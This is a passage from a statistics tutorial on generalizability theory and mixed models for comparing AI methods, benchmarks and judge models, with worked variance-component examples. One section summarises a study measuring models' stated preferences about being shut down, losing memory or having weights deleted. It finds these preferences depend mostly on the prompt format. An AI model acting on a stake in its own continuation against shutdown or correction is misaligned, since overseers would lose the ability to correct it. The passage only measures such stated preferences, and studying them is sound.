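Another criticism is that nobody can define the universe. *There is no generalizability crisis* (Lakens, Tunç and Tunç, 2022) argues against Yarkoni that the set of all possible ways to test a psychological concept is impossible to define, and that a concept is more than the sum of its tests. This has some force for a concept like working memory. The universe is usually easier to define when comparing methods, because a researcher can describe the jobs that users might give the method. The description doesn't have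 to list every member. For example, "datasets of short factual statements in English, labelled true or false by people" is enough to decide whether a new dataset counts. The choice of universe also affects the answer, because a narrower universe will usually have a smaller σa. If a researcher can't say what would count as another task, the claim itself has a problem, whichever error bar is reported.

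Yarkoni, by contrast, holds that if a study did not vary a facet, its conclusion should not extend beyond the level used. His main example is a replication of the "verbal overshadowing" effect, in which describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise later. More than 2,000 participants at 31 sites all watched the same video of a perpetrator. On his strict reading, the result applies only to that video and the one line-up that followed it.

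Claims that narrow would leave most studies with little to report. Yarkoni also demonstrates a less drastic option: assume a plausible variance for the facet that the study held constant, and check whether the conclusion still holds. He added a variance of 0.05 for differences between videos, which was smaller than the variance of 0.075 between sites in the same data, and the 95% interval for the effect widened enough to include negative values.

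The same method applies to interpretability studies that use a single model. Suppose the researcher had run the eight tasks, with 200 inputs each, in one model. The standard error would be 2.9 points for a claim about that model. Adding the variance between models from the running example (σb = 4) raises it to 5.0 for a claim about models of the same kind. σb can't be estimated from one model, so the second figure depends on an assumed value, which readers can replace with one they find more credible.

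### The facets one by one

The table gives the claim that each choice permits.

| Facet | Claim if random | Claim if fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A is better at tasks of a described kind | A is better at the listed tasks |
| Model | A is better in models of a described kind | A is better in the named models |
| Seed | The procedure that produces A is better | This trained copy of A is better |
| Prompt | A is better under any equivalent wording | A is better under the quoted prompt |
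| Input | A is better on similar inputs | A scored higher on exactly these inputs |
| Judge | Comparable judges would prefer A | The named judges prefer A |
| Implementation | A is better in any reasonable set-up | A is better in the stated set-up |

Tasks are random in most papers that propose a method, because a method such as a probe is meant to work beyond the datasets used to test it. Tasks are fixed when the goal is to meet a requirement on a specific list of them. For example, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses the safety benchmark AILuminate as a test case. AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm, and a developer that must meet a standard in those 12 doesn't need to generalize to other categories. The test prompts within each category remain random because they represent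 other possible prompts in that category.

Seeds are the only facet that meets Wike and Church's standard, because a random-number generator samples them. They should be treated as random when the claim is about a training procedure, but as fixed when it is about a finished probe. In the running example, if the researcher trained each probe once per combination of task and model, differences due to the seed are part of c. The standard error of 0.58 leaves out c, so it applies only to those trained probes. If 9 of the 25 units of variance in c came from seeds, a claim about the two procedures on the same tasks and models would need a standard error of 0.84.

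Prompts are random if they are interchangeable wordings of one request. To be interchangeable in Messing's sense, the variants must keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Asking a model to reason step by step changes more than the wording, so he would treat it as a separate factor in the design. A prompt is fixed when it is part of the product, as when a company always runs its auditing tool with the same instructions.

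In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts that they treated as a random facet. Four of the prompts make minor changes to a baseline, such as a paraphrase or some spelling errors. Five others apply different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona or a worked example. The variance between all ten therefore measures the combined effect of prompting strategy and wording, and it would be too large for an error bar on rewording alone.

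Whether to treat judges (the models or people who grade answers) as random is disputed. Messing classifies the judge model as fixed because researchers choose judges deliberately and generally do not aim to draw conclusions about a population of judges. But his standard error formula includes a term for differences between judges, divided by the number of judges. He acknowledges that the resulting 95% intervals are too wide for a claim about a fixed panel, covering the true value 99 to 100% of the time.

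The wider interval is often the appropriate one. On 141 AILuminate responses graded by three judges, differences between judges and the judges' interactions with items and prompts made up 73% of the variance of the average safety rating. If a safety score would change under another respectable judge, its error bar should include variation between judges. When one judge grades both methods, the judge's general leniency cancels out of the difference in scores, and only a tendency to favour one method's style of answer affects the comparison.

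Implementation choices include the software library, the method for ablating parts of a model, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Messing compares temperature to a dose, which a researcher sets and reports but does not sample. Any other setting with a meaningful scale or a reason behind it should also be treated as fixed, with results reported at several values if they differ. Arbitrary choices are better treated as random. Messing includes an agent's harness (its system prompt, tools and control loop) in this group and counts different harnesses as prompt variants. That is reasonable for a claim about the underlying model, but not for a buyer choosing between complete agents, because the harness is part of each agent.

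### Few models, and related ones

Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold in other models but have access to only a handful. When there are very few independent models, Lin proposes reporting model-level results as a description of the models tested and generalizing over items instead, since items are plentiful and can come from a defined population. With fewer than five independent models, he considers every statistical method for clustered data highly unreliable. He adds that findings rarely carry over from one model family to another. In one comparison he cites, no family led consistently across 11 text-classification tasks.

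One reason to generalize across models is that most people who read a comparison of probes will apply them to a different model. Developers also replace models quickly, and a model can change while keeping its name. Lin cites measurements of GPT-4 that found substantial shifts on several benchmark tasks between its March and June 2023 versions. A claim limited to three models may therefore be of no use by the time anyone acts on it.

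Lin's evidence also supports a wider error bar. If findings rarely carry over between model families, the variation between models is large, and omitting it from a general claim greatly understates the uncertainty. Having too few models to estimate σb well makes σb uncertain but doesn't justify setting it to zero. The descriptive approach is sound if the title and abstract also name the models. In the running example, that means reporting 5 points with a standard error of 2.42 "in these three models". Dropping that qualifier requires a standard error based on an assumed σb, such as 3.35 for a σb of 4 or 5.2 for a σb of 8.

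Available models are also related, since many share training data and a basic architecture, and some are successive versions of one system. The 12 models of Haase and colleagues come from eight providers and include GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2, as well as two versions of Qwen 3 235B, one of which reasons before answering. How similar two related models are depends on the score. The reasoning version of Qwen scored only 0.12 points higher for originality on a scale from 1 to 5, but it produced an average of 30 ideas per answer, compared with 48 for the other version.

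Suppose the three models in the running example are siblings whose values of b(model) have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average value is then 16/3 × (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 10.7, instead of 5.3. The three siblings provide as much information as 1.5 independent models, and the standard error for the wider population rises from 3.35 to 4.07.

The data would instead make the uncertainty look smaller, because siblings tend to agree. The expected variance among the three values of b(model) falls from 16 to 8. A researcher who treated the siblings as independent models would therefore estimate the contribution of models as 8/3, or 2.7, a quarter of the correct figure, and report a standard error of about 2.9. Adding more siblings would not fix this, because the part of b(model) that they share never averages out, so a model from another developer adds more information than a fourth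 sibling.

Whether shared features count as a source of error depends on the universe of models the claim covers. If the claim is about language models of the current type, the effect of anything all such models have in common is part of A's average advantage. If the claim extends to future models with a different architecture, the same features could make the estimate wrong, and we cannot tell by how much from any sample of current models.

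The universe can also be small. Suppose the claim is only about the 12 open models large enough to be of interest. Testing three of them at random covers a quarter of the universe, which reduces the models' contribution to the variance by a quarter and the standard error to about 3.1. Testing all 12 removes that contribution. A fixed facet is this limiting case, in which the study covers every level the claim is about.

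### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this distinction to benchmark questions. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. Inputs are therefore a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy.

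The report's announcement, NIST's *New Report*, notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions ten times, and one leads by 4 points. Repeated attempts at a question vary with a standard deviation of 30 points for each model, and the true difference between the models varies across questions with a standard deviation of 40. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between attempts matters. The variance of the lead is 2 × 30²/(10 × 200) = 0.9, so the standard error is 0.95 and the lead is significant. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds 40²/200 = 8 to the variance. This raises the standard error to 3.0, so the lead could easily be due to the questions chosen.

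Evaluators most often compute the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but NIST found that it gives wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses it without deciding which accuracy to estimate has in effect chosen generalized accuracy. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator, but observes that evaluators often want to treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set.

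Generalized accuracy is still narrower than most claims about methods. A trained probe normally gives the same answer for the same activations, so if tasks, models and inputs are all fixed, A's lead of 5 points has no sampling error. Treating inputs as random, as generalized accuracy does, raises the standard error only to 0.58. Treating tasks and models as random too raises it to 3.35.

### A decision procedure

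1. Before looking at the results, write the conclusion as one sentence that describes the tasks, models and other conditions it covers.
2. For each facet, ask whether another researcher could change its levels and still be testing that sentence. If so, treat the facet as random. If the change would make it a different claim, treat the facet as fixed.
3. If the study includes every level that the sentence covers, treat the facet as fixed.
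4. For each random facet, count how many levels are independent, grouping models from one family, questions from one template and other close relatives.
5. If a random facet has one level, or too few to estimate its variation, either name those levels in the sentence or assume a variance from similar studies and show how the conclusion changes with it.
6. Report the standard error next to the sentence it belongs to. If some readers will use the tested models and others will not, give a sentence and a standard error for each group.

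## Generalizability theory: variance components and reliability coefficients

We have so far calculated the standard errors for probes A and B as if the standard deviations σa, σb, σc and σe were known, but in a real study the researcher has to estimate them from the scores. Generalizability theory offers a way to do this, and two coefficients that summarise how reliable a set of scores is. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the first full account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), a book about psychological and educational tests. Shavelson and Webb wrote a short primer in 1991, and Robert Brennan extended the theory over several decades.

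Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term, while generalizability theory divides the error by source. In Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992), an investigator wants to measure how well people write. The people are the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to tell apart. Essay prompts and raters are facets.

The investigator first runs a G study (G for generalizability), in which a sample of people write on several prompts and several raters mark every essay. This yields a variance component for each facet and each interaction, all on the scale of a single score. A D study (D for decision) then uses those components, without new data, to predict how precise an average over, say, three prompts and two raters would be. The result depends on the universe of generalization. In Brennan's example, treating prompts as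 fixed raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.74 to 0.88.

Anything can be the object of measurement. A language model is the object when a benchmark ranks models, but a facet when a study compares probes.

### From mean squares to variance components

Suppose a researcher scores four methods once on each of six tasks. The accuracies below are invented, and this example is separate from the one with probes A and B.

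| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 91 | 64 | 94 | 67 | 85 | 58 | 76.5 |
| Q | 74 | 65 | 84 | 63 | 81 | 56 | 70.5 |
| R | 83 | 58 | 75 | 68 | 68 | 59 | 68.5 |
| S | 68 | 57 | 75 | 62 | 66 | 59 | 64.5 |
| Average | 79 | 61 | 82 | 65 | 75 | 58 | 70 |

The four method averages have a variance of 25. Part of that variance is due to chance, because each average includes whatever was peculiar to that method on those six tasks. We can estimate how much by comparing each score with the score predicted from its method and task averages. P averages 6.5 points above the overall mean and task 1 averages 9 above it, so the predicted score for P on task 1 is 85.5. P scored 91, which leaves a residual of 5.5. The 24 squared residuals add up to 450, and dividing by their 15 degrees of freedom (3 × 5) gives a residual mean square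 of 30.

A method's average over six tasks contains a sixth of the residual variance of 30, or 5. Subtracting this from 25, the variance of the method averages, leaves an estimated variance component of 20 for methods. The task averages have a variance of 100, and each is taken over four methods, so the estimated component for tasks is 100 − 30/4 = 92.5.

Statisticians usually write this with mean squares. The mean square for methods is the variance of the method averages times the number of tasks, 25 × 6 = 150, and the one for tasks is 100 × 4 = 400. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the estimators for this design, which for n_m methods and n_t tasks are

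σ²(method) = [MS(method) − MS(residual)]/n_t = (150 − 30)/6 = 20

σ²(task) = [MS(task) − MS(residual)]/n_m = (400 − 30)/4 = 92.5

σ²(residual) = MS(residual) = 30.

Tasks differ in difficulty far more than methods differ in quality, which is typical when the methods are all serious candidates.

### Two coefficients

Whether the residual and task components count as error depends on how the researcher will use the scores. For ranking the methods, task difficulty cancels out, so only the residual matters, and averaging over six tasks divides it by six. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is the share of the variance in observed averages that reflects real differences between methods:

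Eρ² = σ²(method)/[σ²(method) + σ²(residual)/n_t] = 20/(20 + 5) = 0.80.

Roughly, if the researcher scored many such methods on two separate sets of six tasks, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.80.

The level of a score is less reliable than the ranking. Suppose a company will install a method only if its accuracy on tasks of this kind exceeds 75%. P averages 76.5, but these six tasks may be easier than most, so the task component is now error too. The dependability coefficient, Φ, includes it:

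Φ = 20/[20 + (92.5 + 30)/6] = 20/40.4 = 0.49.

The standard error of a single method's level is √20.4, or 4.5 points, which is too large to tell whether P would clear the threshold on other tasks.

The D study below repeats these calculations for other numbers of tasks. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between two methods, √(2 × 30/n_t).

| Tasks | Eρ² | Φ | Standard error of a difference |
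|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.6 |

A ranking of methods based on one task has a reliability coefficient of 0.40. Reaching 0.80 takes about four times as many tasks for the methods' absolute scores as for their ranking.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026) shows that models can rank people about equally well but differ greatly in the level of their scores. Eleven language models rated 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. The people interviewed were the object of measurement, and the models, wordings and answer formats were the facets. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between people for 10.5%. Dependability was 0.11 for one model with one wording and format,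 and only 0.53 after averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats. Two of the models ranked people almost equally well, but at the same cut-off one would have flagged 24% of people for depression and the other 80%.

### When methods are the object

Test theorists usually study hundreds of people drawn from some population, so σ²(person) describes that population. Researchers compare only a few methods, which they choose deliberately. Someone probably chose the four methods above because they were interesting, so σ²(method) = 20 mostly describes that choice.

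A researcher can therefore easily inflate the coefficient by adding a weak baseline. If the baseline averages 50% and the residual variance stays the same, the variance component for methods rises from 20 to about 94 and Eρ² rises from 0.80 to 0.95. P still leads Q by 6 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the baseline adds no evidence about which of them is better.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed the same dependence for judge models. Zhu simulated a judge that errs on 4.72% of its verdicts and changed only how widely the answers varied in quality. KR-20, which is Eρ² for right-or-wrong items, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as a result. On real data, the judge's verdicts gave a coefficient of 0.5223 and error-free verdicts gave 0.5231. The design had one judge and one prompt, so it contained no variance between judges and the coefficient could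 not reflect any.

A coefficient based on few methods is also very imprecise. Under the usual normal assumptions, the 95% interval for the Eρ² of 0.80 runs from about 0.17 to 0.99. It is this wide because the variance between methods is estimated from four averages, which gives three degrees of freedom. The standard error of a difference uses only the residual variance, which has 15 degrees of freedom. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.9 points, which is wide but usable.

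Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 judgments of AI systems' answers by judge models. The smallest difference between two systems that the benchmark could reliably detect had a bootstrap interval of about ±7%, but the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100% of the estimate, even with 42 systems on most of the benchmarks. Anand therefore treats the detectable difference as the main result and reports Eρ² only as an interval.

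Differences between methods are also closer to what most readers want to know. With 15 degrees of freedom, two methods in the example must differ by about 6.7 points before a 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, P's leads over R (8 points) and S (12 points) exceed this threshold, but its lead over Q does not. Many test developers would accept an Eρ² of 0.80, but it does not establish which method is best.

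Coefficients remain useful when there are many objects and the question is about the instrument, such as whether a benchmark can rank language models in general. Even then, Brennan holds that a coefficient alone is seldom an adequate analysis, and asks for the variance components and error variances as well.

### Negative estimates and merged terms

The estimate of a variance component can be negative because it is calculated by subtraction. If the mean square for methods had been 24, the estimate would have been (24 − 30)/6 = −1, which is impossible for a variance. Negative estimates are common in small studies. With four methods and six tasks, one would occur more than half the time if the methods did not differ, and about one time in ten if the true component were 20.

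Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows Brennan and Cronbach's group in doing so before computing any coefficient. The zero means that the study could not separate the component from noise, so it doesn't show that methods are equally good or that tasks don't matter. Likelihood estimation, which the next section covers, can also produce a zero, which needs the same caution.

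Having only one score per cell causes a different problem. P scored 5.5 points more on task 1 than its average and the task's average would predict. P may suit task 1, or it may have been lucky in that run. The residual of 30 combines the method-by-task interaction with all remaining noise, and no calculation on these 24 scores can separate the two. The essay-scoring study has the same problem, because its 14,400 scores are also one per cell. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), which decomposed the errors of language models rating school lessons, has it too. In both studies, the interaction of all four factors is merged with noise.

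Merging interaction and noise is harmless for the standard errors above, which assume new tasks with one score each, but it matters for anyone who plans to repeat runs. Suppose the researcher will score each method ten times on each of six tasks. If the residual is 25 parts interaction and 5 parts noise, Eρ² rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, because repeats do not reduce the interaction. If the residual is 5 parts interaction and 25 parts noise, Eρ² rises to 0.94. Merging also matters when the tasks are fixed, because the interaction is then part of what the study measures and only the noise is error.

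Repeating each run separates the two, provided that each repeat is generated anew. Anand ran every judgment three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical. The service that relayed the requests had cached the first answer and returned it for the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Crossed designs analysed as flat

A flat analysis ignores how the scores are arranged, and it can err in either direction. Suppose the researcher treats each method's six scores as an independent sample, even though all four methods were scored on the same tasks. Differences in task difficulty then count as noise, and the error mean square rises from 30 to 122.5. Reliability appears to be 0.18 instead of 0.80, and the standard error of a difference doubles to 6.4 points, so P's 12-point lead over S no longer looks convincing.

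The opposite error is pseudoreplication. For probes A and B, treating the 24 combinations of task and model as independent would typically give a standard error of about 1.8 points instead of the correct 3.35.

Treating all scores as interchangeable can also lead to wrong predictions. The Spearman–Brown formula, from older test theory, predicts how reliability grows with test length by assuming that all error shrinks as the number of scores grows. Brennan applies it to a Californian science assessment in which students carried out five practical tasks. With one rater, Eρ² was 0.70. The formula predicts 0.82 for twice as many scores, but adding a second rater would raise Eρ² only to 0.72, because most of the error came from students doing better on some tasks than on others. For the same reason, 10 scores from ten tasks and one rater would give a higher Φ (0.80) than 15 scores from five tasks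 and three raters (0.70).

Errors from the instrument can limit reliability. When one judge model grades every answer, Eρ² approaches σ²(system)/[σ²(system) + σ²(system-by-judge)] as the number of questions grows, because more questions do not average out the judge's preference for particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand put this limit at 0.798 for current judges using a general 0–5 scale. One such judge therefore cannot reach 0.80 with any number of questions, while five judges reach it with 30. The limit depends on how the judge is asked, and was 0.986 in a smaller experiment where judges chose the better of two answers.

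### Six models, four scaffolds and a composite safety score

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used generalizability theory to test whether one overall safety score can rank models. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered in four configurations, one direct and three through different scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses.

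Gringras treated models as the object of measurement and scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets. The standard formulas require a complete table, but one cell was missing because the provider had served a different version of Gemini on the sycophancy questions. Gringras therefore excluded Gemini, leaving 80 averages from five models.

The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0 to 0.879. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the variance. That share must exclude differences in overall difficulty between benchmarks, because in the paper's breakdown of individual responses those differences account for 15.1% of the variance and the interaction for only 1.9%. Most of the difference between models therefore depends on the benchmark. On the sycophancy questions, for example, a scaffold that splits each question into sub-questions lowered Claude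 Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A D study projected that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. The published figures imply that nearly all of this gain would come from adding benchmarks. Doubling the scaffolds alone would raise the coefficient to only about 0.27, while tripling the benchmarks alone would raise it to about 0.48.

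These coefficients all depend on the variance between five models. Even if the models were a random sample and nothing else were uncertain, a variance estimated from five values would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. The bootstrap interval is also rough, because a resample of five models usually contains only three or four different ones. Small changes to the analysis changed the coefficient substantially. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing cells, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Every interval included zero.

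Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. The data support that conclusion only in that nobody has shown the composite to be reliable. They don't establish that it is unreliable, because the coefficient was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the bootstrap samples. More responses from the same five models would do little to settle whether it is reliable.

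The standard error of a difference is again more informative. The estimated variance between models (0.00069, with safety on a scale from 0 to 1) and the coefficient of 0.251 imply a standard error of about 6.4 points for the difference between two models' composites. Four of the five models gave safe responses between 66.8% and 70.5% of the time overall, which is too close to rank them by a composite. Opus, at 80.5%, is ahead of the next model by about 1.6 standard errors. These percentages weight benchmarks by their number of questions, so the comparison is approximate.

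The same responses can be used to answer a narrower question precisely. The scaffold that splits questions lowered average safety by 7.3 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras resampled only the questions for that estimate, so it applies only to these models on these benchmarks.

### Measured preferences and the prompts that elicit them

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked how far a model's stated preferences depend on the way researchers elicit them. Earlier studies had reached conflicting results with different models, questions and prompt formats. Hung crossed all three by having eight models judge 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, through five prompt formats, which Hung calls instruments. In one instrument, the model chooses between two outcomes. In another, it states how much of one outcome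 it would trade for another. Each combination ran five times, producing 11,400 scored responses.

The object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it orders the 15 outcomes compared with other models. The model-by-outcome component (0.0279) measures the part of the profile that is stable across instruments, and the model-by-instrument-by-outcome component (0.1963) measures the part that changes with the instrument. The variance between repeats was 0.3279. The instrument-dependent component made up 87.6% of the first two combined. To check whether noisy estimates alone could produce so large a share, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instruments had no effect on preferences. The share averaged 27.8% in those simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

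With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

The coefficient falls to 0.051 with one instrument and one repeat, as when researchers ask each question once in a single format. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would require about 38 instruments.

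That projection is probably optimistic for new kinds of instruments. Averaged over models, two of the five instruments ranked outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) and another two correlated at 0.86, but instruments of different kinds hardly agreed. If individual models show the same pattern, the five instruments provide less information than five unrelated ones would, and the agreement within pairs makes preferences look more stable than they are.

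The variance components also come from only five of the eight planned models, because the other three, including Claude, returned too few usable answers for a complete table. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates. Models that refuse may well have different preferences from the rest, so we can infer little about them from the coefficient.

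Hung then analysed each outcome separately. For four of the 15, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, the estimated variance between models was negative and was set to zero. Hung concludes that these instruments cannot distinguish between the models on these outcomes, not that the models are indifferent to them. Preferences about human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, the only one above 0.80. With five models, its 95% interval under normal assumptions runs from about 0.60 to 0.99. It is also the highest of 15 estimates, so part of its lead is probably due to chance.

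## Mixed models and their alternatives

The mean-square formulas of generalizability theory require a complete table with the same number of scores in every cell, which real comparisons seldom produce. One dataset may have 2,000 inputs and another 50, the largest model may run out of memory on the longest task, and a published baseline may cover only half the tasks. A mixed model can still estimate a method's average advantage, and how much that advantage varies, from such data. It is a regression that combines fixed effects, which are single unknown numbers such as the average advantage, with random effects, which differ from one task or model to the next and are described by their variance.

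### The formula for two probes

Code each score from probe A as x = ½ and each score from probe B as x = −½. A mixed model for the running example is then

score = β₀ + δx + (u₀ + u₁x) + (v₀ + v₁x) + (w₀ + w₁x) + h + ε,

where the u terms belong to the task, v to the model, w to the combination of task and model, h to the input and ε to the single score. β₀ is the average accuracy of the two probes, and δ is A's average advantage. The terms u₀, v₀ and w₀ are random intercepts, which raise or lower both probes' scores together, as a hard task would. The terms u₁, v₁ and w₁ are random slopes, which change the gap between the probes. Because the two codes are one unit apart, these slopes are the same quantities as a, b and c in the paired difference, with standard deviations of 6, 4 and 5 points.

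In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is

`score ~ method + (1 + method | task) + (1 + method | model) + (1 + method | task:model) + (1 | input)`

Inside each bracket, the part before the bar lists what varies, and the part after it names the units it varies across. The 1 stands for an intercept and `method` for a slope. Each input needs a unique label, because if the inputs in every cell are numbered from 1 to 200, lme4 will treat input 17 in different cells as the same input. If the three models share the same texts, a further term, `(1 + method | text)`, represents each text's shared effect on scores across all three.

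Pooling inputs and fitting a mixed model weight tasks differently when the tasks have unequal numbers of inputs. Suppose that, within one model, one task has 2,000 inputs and another has 50. Pooling would give the first task 40 times the weight of the second. A mixed model instead weights each task by the inverse of its total variance, which is the sampling variance of A's lead plus the variance of the true lead between tasks. The sampling variance is 1,600/2,000 = 0.8 for the large task and 1,600/50 = 32 for the small one, and the between-task variance is 36 + 25 = 61 for both. The weights are therefore proportional to 1/61.8 and 1/93, so the large task gets only about 1.5 times the weight of the small one.

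Missing cells don't bias the estimate of δ as long as the reason they are missing is unrelated to A's advantage in those cells. If the researcher abandoned the tasks on which A kept failing, the estimate will be too high whichever formula is used.

### Random intercepts alone

A common shortcut keeps the intercepts and omits the slopes:

`score ~ method + (1 | task) + (1 | model) + (1 | input)`

This formula assumes that A's true advantage is the same on every task and in every model. The intercepts absorb differences in difficulty, which pairing already removes. Any real variation in the gap ends up in the noise term, which the regression averages over all 4,800 inputs. The standard error is about 0.59, the same as treating the 4,800 differences as independent would give. If the two probes were equally good on average, researchers using this standard error would still conclude that one was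 better in about 73% of studies.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, measured the same problem in simulated psychology experiments. In one design, 24 participants responded to 12 or 24 items, and each item appeared in both conditions. The true average effect was zero, but the effect varied across participants and items. With random intercepts only, tests at the 5% level produced false positives in 44% of the experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. The rate rose with more items because the reported error bar shrank while the number of participants stayed at 24. Adding random slopes reduced the rates to 5.9% and 5.6%. Even an analysis that ignored differences between items did better than random intercepts, with rates of 18% and 14%.

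Some comparisons of language models also leave out random slopes. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) compared seven models with the formula `accuracy ~ model + (1 | test_item)`, which assumes that the gap between two language models is the same on every item. ChatGPT-4 scored 83% and the next best model 66%. That gap may well hold up on other items, but the reported p-values are probably too small for a claim about items in general. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a random intercept for each paper when it compared language models on reviewing literature, and found no clear difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and four others. Omitting slopes matters less there, because error bars that are too narrow do not explain a failure to find a difference.

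### How many slopes to keep

Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" structure, which includes every random slope that the design allows. For the two probes, that means all three slopes in the formula. The design allows a slope only for units tested with both methods. If A ran on four tasks and B on four others, the data could not show how the gap varies from task to task, and the task intercepts would account for the uncertainty instead. Of the 20 articles using mixed models that Barr and colleagues examined in one psycholinguistics journal, three had the maximal structure, six had intercepts only, and six did not describe their random effects.

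The maximal structure can reduce statistical power. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) simulated reaction times for 50 participants and 20 items, with a real effect of 25 milliseconds that was the same for everyone. The maximal structure detected the effect in 36% of experiments, compared with 46% for random intercepts alone. When there was no effect, its false positive rate was 3.0%, so the test was stricter than necessary. They recommend starting from the maximal structure and removing terms until removing another would significantly worsen the fit, using a lenient significance threshold of 20%. When the true slopes were small, this procedure detected more real effects than the maximal structure, and its false positive rate was not much higher.

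The main question is whether a test can identify which slopes are needed. Barr and colleagues argue that in small datasets a test will often miss real variation because it has too little power, so needed slopes will be dropped. The running example supports them. With three models, an F-test would miss the true variation between models (σb = 4) in about 52% of studies at the 5% level and about 30% at the 20% level. A researcher who then dropped the slope would report a standard error of about 2.4 instead of 3.35 and still make a claim about models in general.

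Omitting a needed slope is also a much larger error than including an unnecessary one. An unnecessary slope reduced power by about nine percentage points in the simulations of Matuschek and colleagues, while missing slopes raised the false positive rate to 44% or more in those of Barr and colleagues. The second figure reflects a bad case, because the simulated participants and items varied a lot in their reactions, but large differences between tasks are common in comparisons of AI methods too. The slopes for method should therefore stay in the model unless there is outside evidence that the effect hardly varies.

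When lme4 cannot find a stable solution, the safest terms to remove are the correlations between intercepts and slopes. Replacing `|` with `||` removes them if `method` is coded as a number. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, dropping the correlations did not change the false positive rate.

### Estimating a variance from three models

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. It underestimates variances because it treats estimated averages as if they were the true ones, in effect dividing a sum of squares by the number of units instead of by one less. With three models, this makes the variance between models about a third too small. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), lme4's default for numerical scores, corrects this bias. In a complete and balanced table, REML gives the same variance components as the mean-square formulas, as long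 as the formulas give no negative values.

An unbiased variance estimate can still be far off, so the test of δ should use a t-distribution. Satterthwaite's method chooses degrees of freedom to match the uncertainty in the standard error. In the running example it gives about 4.6 degrees of freedom, since much of that uncertainty comes from having only three models. The 95% interval then extends 2.65 standard errors to each side, from −3.9 to 13.9 points. Using 1.96 standard errors would narrow the interval to −1.6 to 11.6 points and raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%. The Kenward–Roger method adjusts the degrees of freedom too, but also enlarges the standard error to allow for error in the estimated variances, which helps most in small, unbalanced studies. The R package lmerTest offers both methods.

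Neither method helps when the estimated variance is exactly zero. With a true σb of 4, REML would estimate the variance between models as zero in about 18% of studies like the running example. It would estimate the variance between the eight tasks as zero in only about 3%. lme4 warns of a "singular fit" but still prints a standard error, which now omits variation between models. Satterthwaite's method also treats the variance as truly zero. Nonzero estimates are hardly more trustworthy, because the 95% interval for a variance computed from three values runs from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate.

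A researcher who treats the three models as fixed can use the formula

`score ~ method * model + (1 + method | task) + (1 + method | task:model) + (1 | input)`

which estimates A's advantage in each of the named models. A claim about other models needs information about σb from outside the study.

### Shrinkage, priors and HiBayES

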